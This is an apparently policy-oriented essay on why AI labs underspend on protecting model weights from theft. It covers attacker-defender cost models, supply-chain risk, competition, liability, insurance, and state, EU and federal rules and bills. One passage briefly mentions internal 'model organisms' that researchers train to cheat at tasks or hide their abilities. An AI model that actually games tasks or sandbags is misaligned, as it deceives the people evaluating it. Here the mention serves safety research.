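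The lab's share of the loss also depends on the thief. Criminals who published the weights would give the lab's customers a free alternative. An intelligence service that ran the model in secret might cost the lab hardly any sales, even if it used the model to break into other countries' power grids. A lab may therefore have the weakest financial reason to stop the thieves who could do the most damage.

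### An attacker who tries again

Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed, but a state can respond to a better defence by trying harder. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add an attacker who can make as many attempts as it likes. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and a success is worth G. The attacker chooses the number of attempts, y, that gives the highest expected profit:

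G × (1 − (1 − s)^y) − c × y

The attacker gives up only when s is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G). When an attempt costs little compared with the prize, this threshold is close to c/G, the point where a single attempt stops being worth its cost. "Price of Deterrence" is Ebel and Mitra's term for what a defender must spend to bring s down to the threshold.

The table applies their model to the same lab. It assumes, again for illustration, that a state values the weights at $2 billion and that each attempt costs $10 million, the full budget of an OC4 operation.

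| Lab spends | Chance per attempt | Attempts by the state | Overall chance of theft | Total cost to the lab | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 17 | 98% | $19.6 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 billion | 10% | 29 | 95% | $20.1 billion | $172 billion |
| $5 billion | 3.3% | 56 | 85% | $22.1 billion | $158 billion |
| $10 billion | 1.8% | 71 | 73% | $24.6 billion | $141 billion |
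| $20 billion | 1.0% | 68 | 48% | $29.6 billion | $106 billion |
| $39.1 billion | 0.5% | 0 | 0% | $39.1 billion | $39 billion |

The first $10 billion of security spending cuts each attempt's chance of success by a factor of about eleven, but the state tries four times as often, so the overall chance of theft falls only from 98 to 73 percent. Each dollar spent saves the lab about 50 cents. The lab's cheapest option is to spend nothing on this threat, while the public would be best off if it spent the full $39.1 billion. Spending $5 billion, which would be the right amount if the state didn't respond by trying more often, leaves an 85 percent chance of theft.

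Ebel and Mitra show that a defender's best choice is always to spend enough for complete deterrence, to spend nothing, or to spend one particular amount in between. A small change in circumstances can move the best choice from one extreme to the other. In one of their examples, the defender pays for complete deterrence if its initial chance of a breach is below about 80 percent and spends nothing if it is higher.

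The table probably exaggerates a state's persistence. In the model, every attempt has the same chance of success, however many have failed before it. But a state that had failed 30 times would suspect that the defence was better than expected, and its attempts would put the lab on alert. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can carry out somewhat more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so 71 against one company would also take up much of a year's capacity. Still, a partial defence is worth much less against an attacker who can try again than against one who tries only once.

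Criminals are cheaper to deter. Suppose a gang starts with a 4 percent chance of success per attempt, spends $1 million each time and could sell the weights for $50 million. With the same formula for S, about $1 billion of security would make the attack unprofitable and save the lab around $10 billion in expected losses. A lab facing both threats could sensibly buy only enough protection to stop the gang, which is roughly what SL3 is for.

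Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that existing incentives might be enough to get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a company's total budget, but said clearly that this was not a careful estimate.

### When other companies can lose the weights

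A lab that runs its models in other companies' data centres depends on those companies' security as well as its own, because thieves look for the easiest way in. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose designs cost more than $50 billion to develop. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies on the project and used that access to reach others.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes a weakest-link problem, in which reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort. A lab and its cloud provider can face this problem when both hold the weights. If attackers have a 1 percent chance of stealing the weights from the lab and, independently, a 10 percent chance of stealing them from the provider, the combined risk is 10.9 percent. Halving the lab's own risk lowers the total only to about 10.5 percent, so the lab has little reason to do it unless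 the provider improves too.

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, study how this affects each firm's decision, beginning with airlines. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag that another airline failed to screen. Protecting yourself is useful only if the disaster would not have reached you through someone else. For a lab, the value of protection is:

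p × (1 − q)ⁿ × L

Here p is the chance of a direct theft that protection would prevent, n is the number of unprotected partners, and q is the chance of a theft through each of them. With p at 10 percent, q at 50 percent and L at $20 billion, protection is worth $2 billion to the lab if all its partners are secure, $1 billion if one is not, and about $63 million if five are not.

If protection costs $1.5 billion, two identical firms could both buy it or both go without, because each should buy it only if the other does. But a lab and its cloud provider are not identical. If a theft would cost the provider only $5 billion, protection is worth at most $500 million to it. The provider won't pay $1.5 billion, so the lab shouldn't either.

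Contracts can solve some of this. A large lab can switch providers, pay part of its provider's security costs, or require the provider to meet a security standard. A provider that owns shares in the lab also bears some of the lab's loss. But a contract works only if the lab can check what the provider does. Many labs also rely on free software whose volunteer developers have no contract with anyone. Every lab would benefit if one of them paid to fix that software, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it. Lentso (2025) extended the Gordon–Loeb model to two connected firms and found that they spend too little for this reason when their security efforts add together. The firms still spent too little when the model let them learn from experience.

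*Protecting shared information in networks* (2019) looks at firms that hold copies of one another's documents. When attacks are random, each firm ignores the risk that its document will leak through another firm, because its own spending can't change that risk. It therefore spends the same amount however widely it has shared the document, although the best amount for the group depends on how much the firms share.

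A state that wants a frontier model, but doesn't much care whose, can also target the weakest link among rival labs. Each lab then has some reason to be a little more secure than its competitors. That may protect the lab, but the public gains little if the state steals a similar model from another lab.

### Security that buyers cannot see

Even customers who want better security can't easily pay for it, because they can't tell which labs have it. Suppose reaching SL4 costs a lab $1 billion a year, and customers would together pay the lab an extra $2 billion a year if they knew it had done so. If they think only one in five labs that claim SL4 has reached it, they will pay any lab that makes the claim an extra $400 million. An honest lab would then lose $600 million a year by reaching SL4, while a lab that falsely claimed it would gain $400 million.

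Proof of a lab's security would solve this problem, but publishing full details of its defences would help attackers, so a trusted inspector would have to check them in private.

Customers may also place little value on protecting the weights. A bank that uses an AI model wants its own data kept safe, but it loses little if a foreign government gets a copy of the weights. Government buyers are more likely to care, since their country could suffer from the theft. Without government buyers, labs might be able to charge extra for protecting customers' data but not for protecting the weights.

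Senior managers also find it hard to judge their own company's security. They can see whether a product launched on time, but a year without a known theft may be due to good security, luck or a failure to detect a theft. Gordon and Loeb say their model leaves out conflicts of interest between senior managers and the head of security. Those conflicts could be serious at a lab, because managers and staff can sell shares long before a theft is discovered. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reporting that OpenAI let current and former employees sell up to $30 million of shares each in October 2025. About 600 of them sold $6.6 billion worth, an average of $11 million each. Anyone who sold all their shares would lose no money if the weights turned out to have already leaked.

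### Rivals who do not slow down

Competition makes strong security more expensive for a lab that adopts it alone. Suppose two labs are considering SL4, which would reduce each lab's expected losses from theft by $1 billion more than it costs. But SL4 slows research, and a lab that adopts it alone loses $3 billion in profit to its faster rival. The table shows the first lab's gain or loss in this example.

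| | Rival adopts SL4 | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lab adopts SL4 | Gains $1 billion | Loses $2 billion |
| Lab does not | Gains $3 billion | No change |

The lab makes more money by not adopting SL4, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither adopts it, and both miss the $1 billion they could have had. Ladish calls this a "tragedy of the commons", and he expects some companies would hold back even if a few devoted all their resources to the problem.

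There is no dilemma if the slowdown costs a lab less than $1 billion in lost business, because SL4 then pays for itself whatever the rival does. Rivalry should therefore discourage strict limits on researchers much more than it discourages guards or tamper-proof logs. It still discourages those cheaper measures somewhat, since money spent on guards can't be spent on chips.

A theft can also hurt the victim's competitors. If a Chinese company used a model stolen from one American lab to catch up, every American lab would face a stronger rival, including those that had guarded their weights well. A lab deciding how much to spend on security has no financial reason to count its competitors' losses.

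### Models that are not for sale

The gap between private and social loss may be widest for models that a lab uses only internally. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds. Some are ordinary models without their safeguards, which staff use for safety tests. Others are "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave, for example by cheating at tasks or hiding their abilities. Labs also train some models further on dangerous subjects, such as biology, to find out how much they could help an attacker.

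If the theft of an internal model would cost the lab only $5 billion, the formula from the first example gives no reason to spend anything extra:

z = √(0.2 × 5) − 1 = 0

The right amount for the public would still be $5 billion if the total loss were $180 billion.

Among internal models, this argument is strongest for a capable one that the lab has decided is too dangerous to sell. The lab would lose no direct revenue if that model were stolen, though a rival could still use it to speed up research or train a competing product. The argument is weaker for a version of a commercial model without safeguards, which contains nearly everything the lab sells, so losing it would hurt sales about as much as losing the public version. A small model organism may be worth little to the lab or to a thief.

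A lab's safety policy could make up for the weak financial incentive by requiring protection that matches the danger. OpenAI's framework requires this for models that reach or seem likely to reach its "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release them. But the essay says the extra security measures are vague or missing, and that OpenAI appears to be an exception in accepting the principle at all. It also warns that some internal versions of models may never go through the tests that would trigger stronger protection.

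### Reasons to expect labs to spend more

Labs own the weights, and the companies' value depends heavily on staying ahead. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and that Anthropic expected to raise money that summer at a valuation of around $900 billion. If a theft cut 5 percent from a $900 billion valuation, shareholders would lose $45 billion. The earlier formula would then justify $2 billion of spending instead of $1 billion:

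z = √(0.2 × 45) − 1 = 2

After a theft, a lab could also lose government contracts, which matter more to its future than you would guess from their current revenue, and its reputation with regulators and staff could suffer. The 5 percent here is only an assumption, and evidence is needed on how much companies lose after a breach. Even so, if the harm to everyone else were still $160 billion, the best amount of security spending for the public would be about $5.4 billion, well above the lab's $2 billion.

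Labs have expanded their security work. In 2022 Ladish was one of two part-time members of Anthropic's security team. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people and planned to double soon. Anthropic's current approved-software rule and limit on outgoing data bring it closer to SL4, although SL4 calls for a data limit built into hardware.

Higher spending shows that labs respond to the risk, but not that the shortfall is shrinking. If the lab's loss and the total loss in the first example both quadrupled, the lab would raise its spending from $1 billion to $3 billion. The best amount for the public would rise from $5 billion to $11 billion, so the gap would double from $4 billion to $8 billion.

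Some people at the labs may want to close that gap even at a cost to shareholders. Many care about catastrophic risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. Their boards can therefore spend more on security than the company's own expected losses would justify, but the legal form doesn't specify how much more. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a stock market listing could put this freedom under pressure.

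For some models, a lab could even spend too much. Part of what it loses in a theft is someone else's gain, such as when a competitor uses the stolen model to sell the same service for less. If the model could do no serious harm, customers' savings might offset much of the lab's $20 billion loss. If those savings cut society's total loss to $5 billion, the public would be best served by no extra security, and the $1 billion the lab spends would mainly protect its profits.

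## Who pays when weights are stolen?

After a theft, customers and shareholders make the lab bear some of the loss, and courts, insurers and regulators can increase its share. Taxpayers and the people the thief harms bear the rest.

### What a breach usually costs

Most breaches are cheap for the company that suffers them. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) describes Sasha Romanosky's study of 12,000 incidents from a commercial database. A typical breach cost about $200,000, and most cost less than 0.4 percent of the company's annual revenue. Companies lost far more to fraud and bad debts.

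Romanosky concluded that businesses "lack a strong incentive" to spend more on security, and suggested that they might already be spending the right amount. His figures support the first conclusion, but the second follows only if the company bears nearly all of the loss. Romanosky told eWeek that he had not measured harm to outsiders, reputation or share prices. He also left out the value of stolen intellectual property, which is most of what a lab would lose if someone took its weights. Schneier's *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* concludes more carefully that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

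The cost of a typical breach is also a poor guide to the cost of the worst ones. CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020) notes that Romanosky had cost figures for only 921 incidents. Their median cost was $250,000, but the mean was $7.84 million and the largest cost $750 million.

Costs have risen since then. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2025), which draws on a later version of the same database, found that the cost of extreme incidents had risen fivefold to $32 million, and that costs had risen eightfold as a share of revenue. Losses above $1 billion are still rare. Cybersecurity Dive describes an earlier Cyentia study of the 103 largest incidents since 2015, in which the median loss was $47 million and only five companies lost more than $1 billion.

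### How investors react

Share prices can reflect losses that a company is never billed for, such as customers leaving. In *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) studied 307 attacks that exposed personal data at 224 American companies between 2005 and 2017. They could measure the effect on share prices for 165 of these attacks.

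Over the three days around the announcement, the attacked companies' shares did 0.84 percent worse than expected from the market's movements. The shortfall was 1.09 percent when the attackers took financial information, such as card numbers, and 0.23 percent when they did not, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.84 percent figure may be less certain than it looks, because one attack can move a whole industry's shares, and the usual statistical tests assume that each company's result is independent.

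In slides from 2020, Kamiya and colleagues say that direct costs, such as investigations and legal penalties, made up only about 1 percent of the $104 billion that shareholders lost in 75 of the attacks. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers had cost data for only 21 of the 75 attacks and counted the rest as zero. For those 21, direct costs were roughly 5 to 7 percent of shareholder losses. The researchers also selected the 75 attacks partly because the company's share price had fallen.

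*What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* explains that a share price might fall by more than the direct costs of an attack because the attack can teach customers and managers that the company was more vulnerable than they thought. Investors in AI labs may have less to learn, since Anthropic already says that it can't stop a state. On the other hand, none of these attacks took a company's main product.

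The table applies several possible falls in value to a lab worth $900 billion, roughly the valuation Anthropic expected last summer. It uses the earlier illustrative formula and 20 percent chance of theft.

| Fall in share price | Shareholders' loss | Best amount for the lab to spend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84%, the average in the study | $7.6 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 5%, the earlier assumption | $45 billion | $2 billion |
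| 35%, SolarWinds by the end of the month | $315 billion | $6.9 billion |

SolarWinds disclosed its breach in December 2020. Its shares fell by about 25 percent in two days and 35 percent by the end of the month, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. SolarWinds' own software had carried the attack to its customers, so they had good reason to doubt the product.

By contrast, Microsoft's shares rose in the week after it disclosed in 2023 that Chinese hackers had read its customers' email. Investors were excited about its AI products, and customers could not easily move their email elsewhere. A lab whose weights were stolen might see either reaction. Its product would still work, as Microsoft's did, but its lead over competitors might not last.

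The loss also falls on whoever owns the shares when the news comes out. Six days before SolarWinds disclosed that it had been hacked, its two largest investors sold more than $280 million of its shares to a Canadian pension fund. Both said they had not known about the attack. The same could happen to investors who buy shares in an AI lab if a theft stayed secret for years.

Executives seem to lose little. Kamiya and colleagues found no significant change in chief executives' total pay after an attack, although bonuses became a smaller part of it. Competitors' shares fell too, by 0.37 percent over three days, possibly because investors concluded that those companies could also be attacked.

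### Why a victim would struggle to sue

Suppose criminals use a model stolen from an AI lab to attack a hospital, which loses patients' records and has to close for a week. The hospital might sue the lab for negligence. In most American states it would have to prove that the lab owed it a duty of care, that the lab was careless, and that the carelessness caused its loss. The hospital would face several problems, and no court appears to have decided such a case.

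If someone used a stolen model to attack a hospital and the hospital sued the lab that had stored the weights, the lab would probably argue that the thief caused the harm. Courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as breaking the link between someone's carelessness and the damage. They make an exception when the crime is the danger the defendant should have guarded against, as theft is for anyone storing weights. But the hospital was harmed by a second crime, perhaps committed by someone who bought the model from the thief, and a judge could decide that this was too remote from the lab's mistake.

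The hospital would also have to show that the attack would have failed without the stolen model. This gets harder as open-weight models improve. The best one is about six or seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity, so a year after the theft, the lab could plausibly argue that the criminals would have succeeded without its weights.

Many victims could not claim compensation. American courts generally refuse it for purely financial losses in negligence cases, unless the two sides have a contract or the victim has suffered injury or property damage. If an attack cut off a city's power, a shop that lost a week's sales would probably get nothing from the lab.

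Suing the thief would be even less promising if the thief were a foreign government, because American law protects foreign governments from most lawsuits. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a case brought by an American whose home computer in Maryland had been infected with spyware, allegedly by Ethiopia. The court said the exception for wrongful acts applies only if the whole act takes place in the United States, and Ethiopia's part had begun abroad.

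Finally, the lab may not have enough money to pay the victims. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, an unusually large amount for a young company. But it also has about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, and in a bankruptcy the suppliers would compete with the victims for what was left.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Someone who can't pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft has a 90 percent chance of causing $50 billion of harm to outsiders and a 10 percent chance of causing $1,150 billion. The average is $160 billion, as in the earlier example. A lab with $131 billion could pay for the smaller disaster but only about a ninth of the larger one, so even if it lost every lawsuit, it would pay an average of $58 billion:

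0.9 × $50 billion + 0.1 × $131 billion ≈ $58 billion

### Would strict liability help?

Under strict liability, a victim has to prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless. American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Applying it to stolen weights would have clear advantages. Outsiders can hardly judge whether a lab's security was reasonable, but the lab can, and strict liability gives it a reason to use what it knows. The lab would also have to consider whether to train or keep a dangerous model at all, which courts rarely ask in a negligence case.

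*Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978) is a close precedent for the theft of model weights. In 1973, thieves broke into a store of explosives near Anchorage and blew it up to hide an earlier theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the explosives strictly liable and said that the thieves' crime did not excuse them. The court did not have to work out which explosives had done the damage. Tracing harm to stolen weights could be harder, because it could come years later from a modified copy on another continent.

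The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability for advanced AI, with punitive damages in smaller cases where things could easily have gone much worse. A lab would then pay for some of the risk of a catastrophe while it still had the money. The table shows the estimated effects of different rules, assuming that victims trace 20 percent of thefts to the lab and win half of those cases if they have to prove negligence. Both figures are again illustrative.

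| Rule | Average payment per theft | Lab's total loss per theft | Best amount for the lab to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $20 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Negligence | $5.8 billion | $25.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Strict liability | $11.6 billion | $31.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Strict liability, with damages multiplied by five | $26.2 billion | $46.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
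| Lab always pays in full | $160 billion | $180 billion | $5.0 billion |

If only one theft in five is traced, multiplying damages by five should, in theory, make up for the other four. It achieves much less here because the lab runs out of money to pay them.

Strict liability also makes it more expensive for a lab to admit a theft. A lab that finds signs of a break-in might prefer not to investigate thoroughly, and usually no one else would be able to. Strict liability would therefore work better alongside a duty to investigate and report break-ins.

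Another objection is that liability could treat developers unfairly. A lab would be liable for the harm if a foreign state stole its weights, while a company that published an equally dangerous model might not be. Labs can also reasonably say that stopping foreign intelligence services is a government's job.

The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, extend strict liability to software. They probably won't help people harmed by a stolen model, because a manufacturer has a defence if it did not put the product on the market, and a lab could argue that the thief did.

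### What trade-secret law asks of a lab

A lab can sue a thief under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 only if it took "reasonable measures" to keep its weights secret. This gives labs some reason to spend on security, since a careless lab might be unable to sue.

The standard is not very demanding. In a 1970 case, rivals had hired a plane to photograph a DuPont chemical plant under construction. The appeals court said DuPont did not have to guard against "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable methods of espionage". A lab that could stop ordinary criminals would probably qualify, even if a state could get in easily.

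The law is most useful against a company with assets or customers in the United States. In 2020 a jury awarded Motorola about $765 million against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had used code stolen from Motorola, though a judge later reduced the award. The law is less useful against an intelligence service, which has no American sales to lose. If the weights spread across the internet, they stop being a secret, so the lab can pursue the original thief but has little claim against people who download them later.

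### What insurers will not cover

Cyber insurance typically covers investigations, business interruption and some customer claims. It usually excludes the value of stolen trade secrets, so a lab could not use it to insure the largest part of its own loss.

Insurers have also tried to avoid paying for attacks by states. The most important dispute concerned NotPetya, the 2017 attack that spread partly through EternalBlue, a hacking tool stolen from the NSA. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers. They cited an exclusion for "hostile or warlike" acts because the United States and others had blamed Russia for the attack. New Jersey courts ruled in 2022 and 2023 that the exclusion did not apply to an attack on a civilian company's computers. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

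The NotPetya cyberattack, which used a hacking tool stolen from the NSA, is the best precedent for who pays when someone steals a dangerous tool. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Victims and their insurers paid, and the NSA did not compensate them.

Since 31 March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. This exclusion might not apply to a quiet theft of weights, but it might apply to a later state-backed attack on a power grid using the stolen model, when victims would most need the insurance money.

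Some insurers are excluding AI as well. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than 0.2 percent of the $160 billion in the example.

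*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is believable, given that the reinsurer Munich Re estimated that customers worldwide spent only about $15 billion on cyber insurance in 2024.

Romanosky hoped that insurers would improve security by charging careful companies less. That works when insurers can learn from many claims, as they do with car accidents. But insurers have no confirmed theft of frontier weights to learn from, and they have little reason to inspect a lab for a risk their policies exclude.

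### How nuclear plants share the risk

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the worst possible accident at a nuclear plant. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 combined insurance with a limit on what the industry would have to pay. It now has two layers:

- Each plant site must buy $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge, in yearly instalments.

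With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16 billion. If damages exceed that, the companies owe nothing more, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do. After a serious accident, the companies give up many of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. In 2024 Congress extended the system to the end of 2065.

Each owner has a reason to care about the others' safety because it pays for their accidents. A similar pool could give AI labs a reason to inspect one another. The cap weakens this incentive, because the companies pay nothing for damages beyond it. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, around ten times the American pool.

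A pool of AI labs would have far fewer members. If five labs each promised $10 billion, they could cover less than a third of the $160 billion. The pool would also pay only for thefts that someone discovered and connected to the damage, and stolen weights are easier to hide than a reactor accident. Price–Anderson excludes acts of war, and an AI version would need clear terms on whether it covered theft by a state.

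### What the law already requires

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety policies in 2025, and found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary. A few governments have begun to turn parts of those policies into law.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices they use to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law does not set a minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak security. Companies also have a reason to promise less, because the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks.

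Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, but theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A lab would therefore not have to tell the state merely because it discovered that a foreign government had copied its best model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 listed "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights" among reportable incidents, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's. The changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

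The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the equipment that holds them. The accompanying Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how a company can comply. Under the code's security chapter, each company must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The chapter does not clearly require protection against states, though companies must consider other attackers they expect.

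Companies that follow the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of a model's weights, within five days of learning about it, even if nobody was hurt. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

The table compares the maximum penalties with the $20 billion private loss in the example. The last row gives the largest of the fines the SEC imposed on four companies in 2024 for misleading investors about how the SolarWinds attack affected them.

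| Law | Time to report | Penalty | Share of a $20 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Up to $3 million | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | 5 days, under the code | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic | 10% |
| US securities law | 4 business days | $4 million, for Unisys | 0.02% |

In the earlier model, a $1 million fine after every theft would raise the lab's best security budget by only about $50,000. The full European fine would raise it by about $100 million. The American laws may still help by making companies write down what they do, so that courts, customers and whistleblowers can check those statements against the facts.

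### What investors are told

An SEC rule adopted in 2023 gives a listed company four business days to report a cyber incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Thefts that the company hasn't noticed go unreported, and the US attorney general can delay a report for reasons of national security. The theft of a frontier model would almost certainly be material to a lab that sells little else, but it might not be material to a company as large as Google.

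The SEC has had trouble punishing companies for weak security in itself. In 2023 it sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging they had misled investors. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He found the company's general warnings about cyberattacks adequate, but allowed a claim that it had exaggerated its security on its website. The SEC dropped what remained in November 2025. SolarWinds had separately paid $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit.

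That ruling gives companies a reason to warn investors in strong terms. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Investors who buy shares after reading that warning will find it hard to claim later that the company didn't disclose the risk.

A risk warning in a public offering filing does not protect the company if the filing leaves out something important that has already happened. Investors who buy shares in the offering can sue over a seriously misleading filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them, so they would have a much easier case than a hospital attacked with a stolen model.

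As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has a duty to consider people "materially affected by our conduct" (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). But those people can't sue to enforce this duty, because Delaware law allows only shareholders with a large enough stake to do so.

Government restrictions on a lab's products could cost it much more than any of these lawsuits. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended all customers' access until the government lifted them. The filing warns that similar restrictions could return, and that Anthropic could face regulatory action if it fails to keep foreign states away from its technology. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, so a week without sales would cost it about $1.3 billion in revenue, more than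 a thousand times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

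## Which changes in incentives would help most?

Labs underspend on security mainly because some of the harm from a theft falls on outsiders, customers can't see how well the weights are protected, and rivals put pressure on them. States also lose little when an attempt fails. A useful policy has to correct at least one of these problems and work against a state, at a cost the lab or the public can accept. Experience in other industries gives some idea of whether a policy would work.

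### Requiring a level of security

The most direct approach is to set a minimum level of security for each level of dangerous capability. This makes a lab protect outsiders as well as itself, and it stops rivals from gaining by doing less. In the earlier example of two labs deciding on SL4, a lab made $2 billion more by skipping it, whatever its rival did. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion to change that:

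$2 billion ÷ 0.5 = $4 billion

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is far too small. The power to suspend sales would be a much stronger incentive, since just over three weeks without sales would cost Anthropic about $4 billion in revenue.

Anne Neuberger, deputy national security adviser for cyber issues under President Biden, has called for security requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders in September to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes official hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear sites and disease laboratories, with specific safeguards for each level.

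CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that nearly all the state and international frameworks it examined call for security measures such as protecting model weights. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* reports that an Illinois law taking effect on 1 January 2027 requires large developers to adopt safeguards against weight theft and tampering. This is stricter than California's law, which requires developers to describe such safeguards, but a general duty can still let a lab decide which attackers to try to stop.

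Someone other than the lab should judge whether a model has a dangerous capability, because the lab would have an incentive to find that it falls just short. American electric utilities had a similar incentive under the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid, approved in 2008, which let them decide which of their own assets were critical. A company that listed none escaped most of the rules. In April 2009 the security chief of NERC, the body that writes the standards, told the industry that only 31 percent of companies in a survey had identified at least one critical asset. Later versions of the standards set the thresholds, for example by the size of a power plant.

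It is hard to tell how well the grid standards work against states. No publicly known cyberattack has caused a blackout in the United States, but a state able to cause one might be waiting for a war. In 2024 US agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had broken into the office networks of energy, water and other infrastructure operators, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. The grid standards mainly cover control systems, so a utility could comply and still have intruders in its office network.

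A mandatory security level also needs a long lead time. SL4 takes an estimated two to three years to reach, so a rule that applies only once a dangerous model exists would come too late.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

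| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government safety standards for internal and public use | Government evaluators inside the companies |

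The original FRONTIER Act, from July, dealt with theft most clearly. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, as a "critical safety incident" even if no one is hurt. That would close a large gap in California's law, but it would still miss thefts the lab doesn't notice.

MONITOR's approval process could give the government strong leverage over labs' security if security were a condition of approval. But a release decision alone does not protect the weights, because a thief can take them while the lab waits for an answer. If the government blocked a release, the lab would also have a valuable model on its systems that earned no customer revenue.

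SAFE AI at least covers models that a lab uses only internally. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not mention theft of weights. The government could perhaps include security in its safety standards. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and a lab that waited for them before starting on SL4 might not finish until 2030 or later.

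### Outside audits

Audits would mainly help customers, investors and governments, who can't currently see how good a lab's security is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of whole companies, including their protection against model theft. Auditors would see confidential records and interview staff, then publish a summary that leaves out anything useful to an attacker. Such audits would answer Anthropic's complaint that RAND had rated it without access to its systems.

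The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on the company's own statements. The second, which the authors want leading labs to reach soon, gives auditors more access and relies less on those statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Some of the authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, which could gain business from compulsory audits, but the authors are frank about how immature the methods are.

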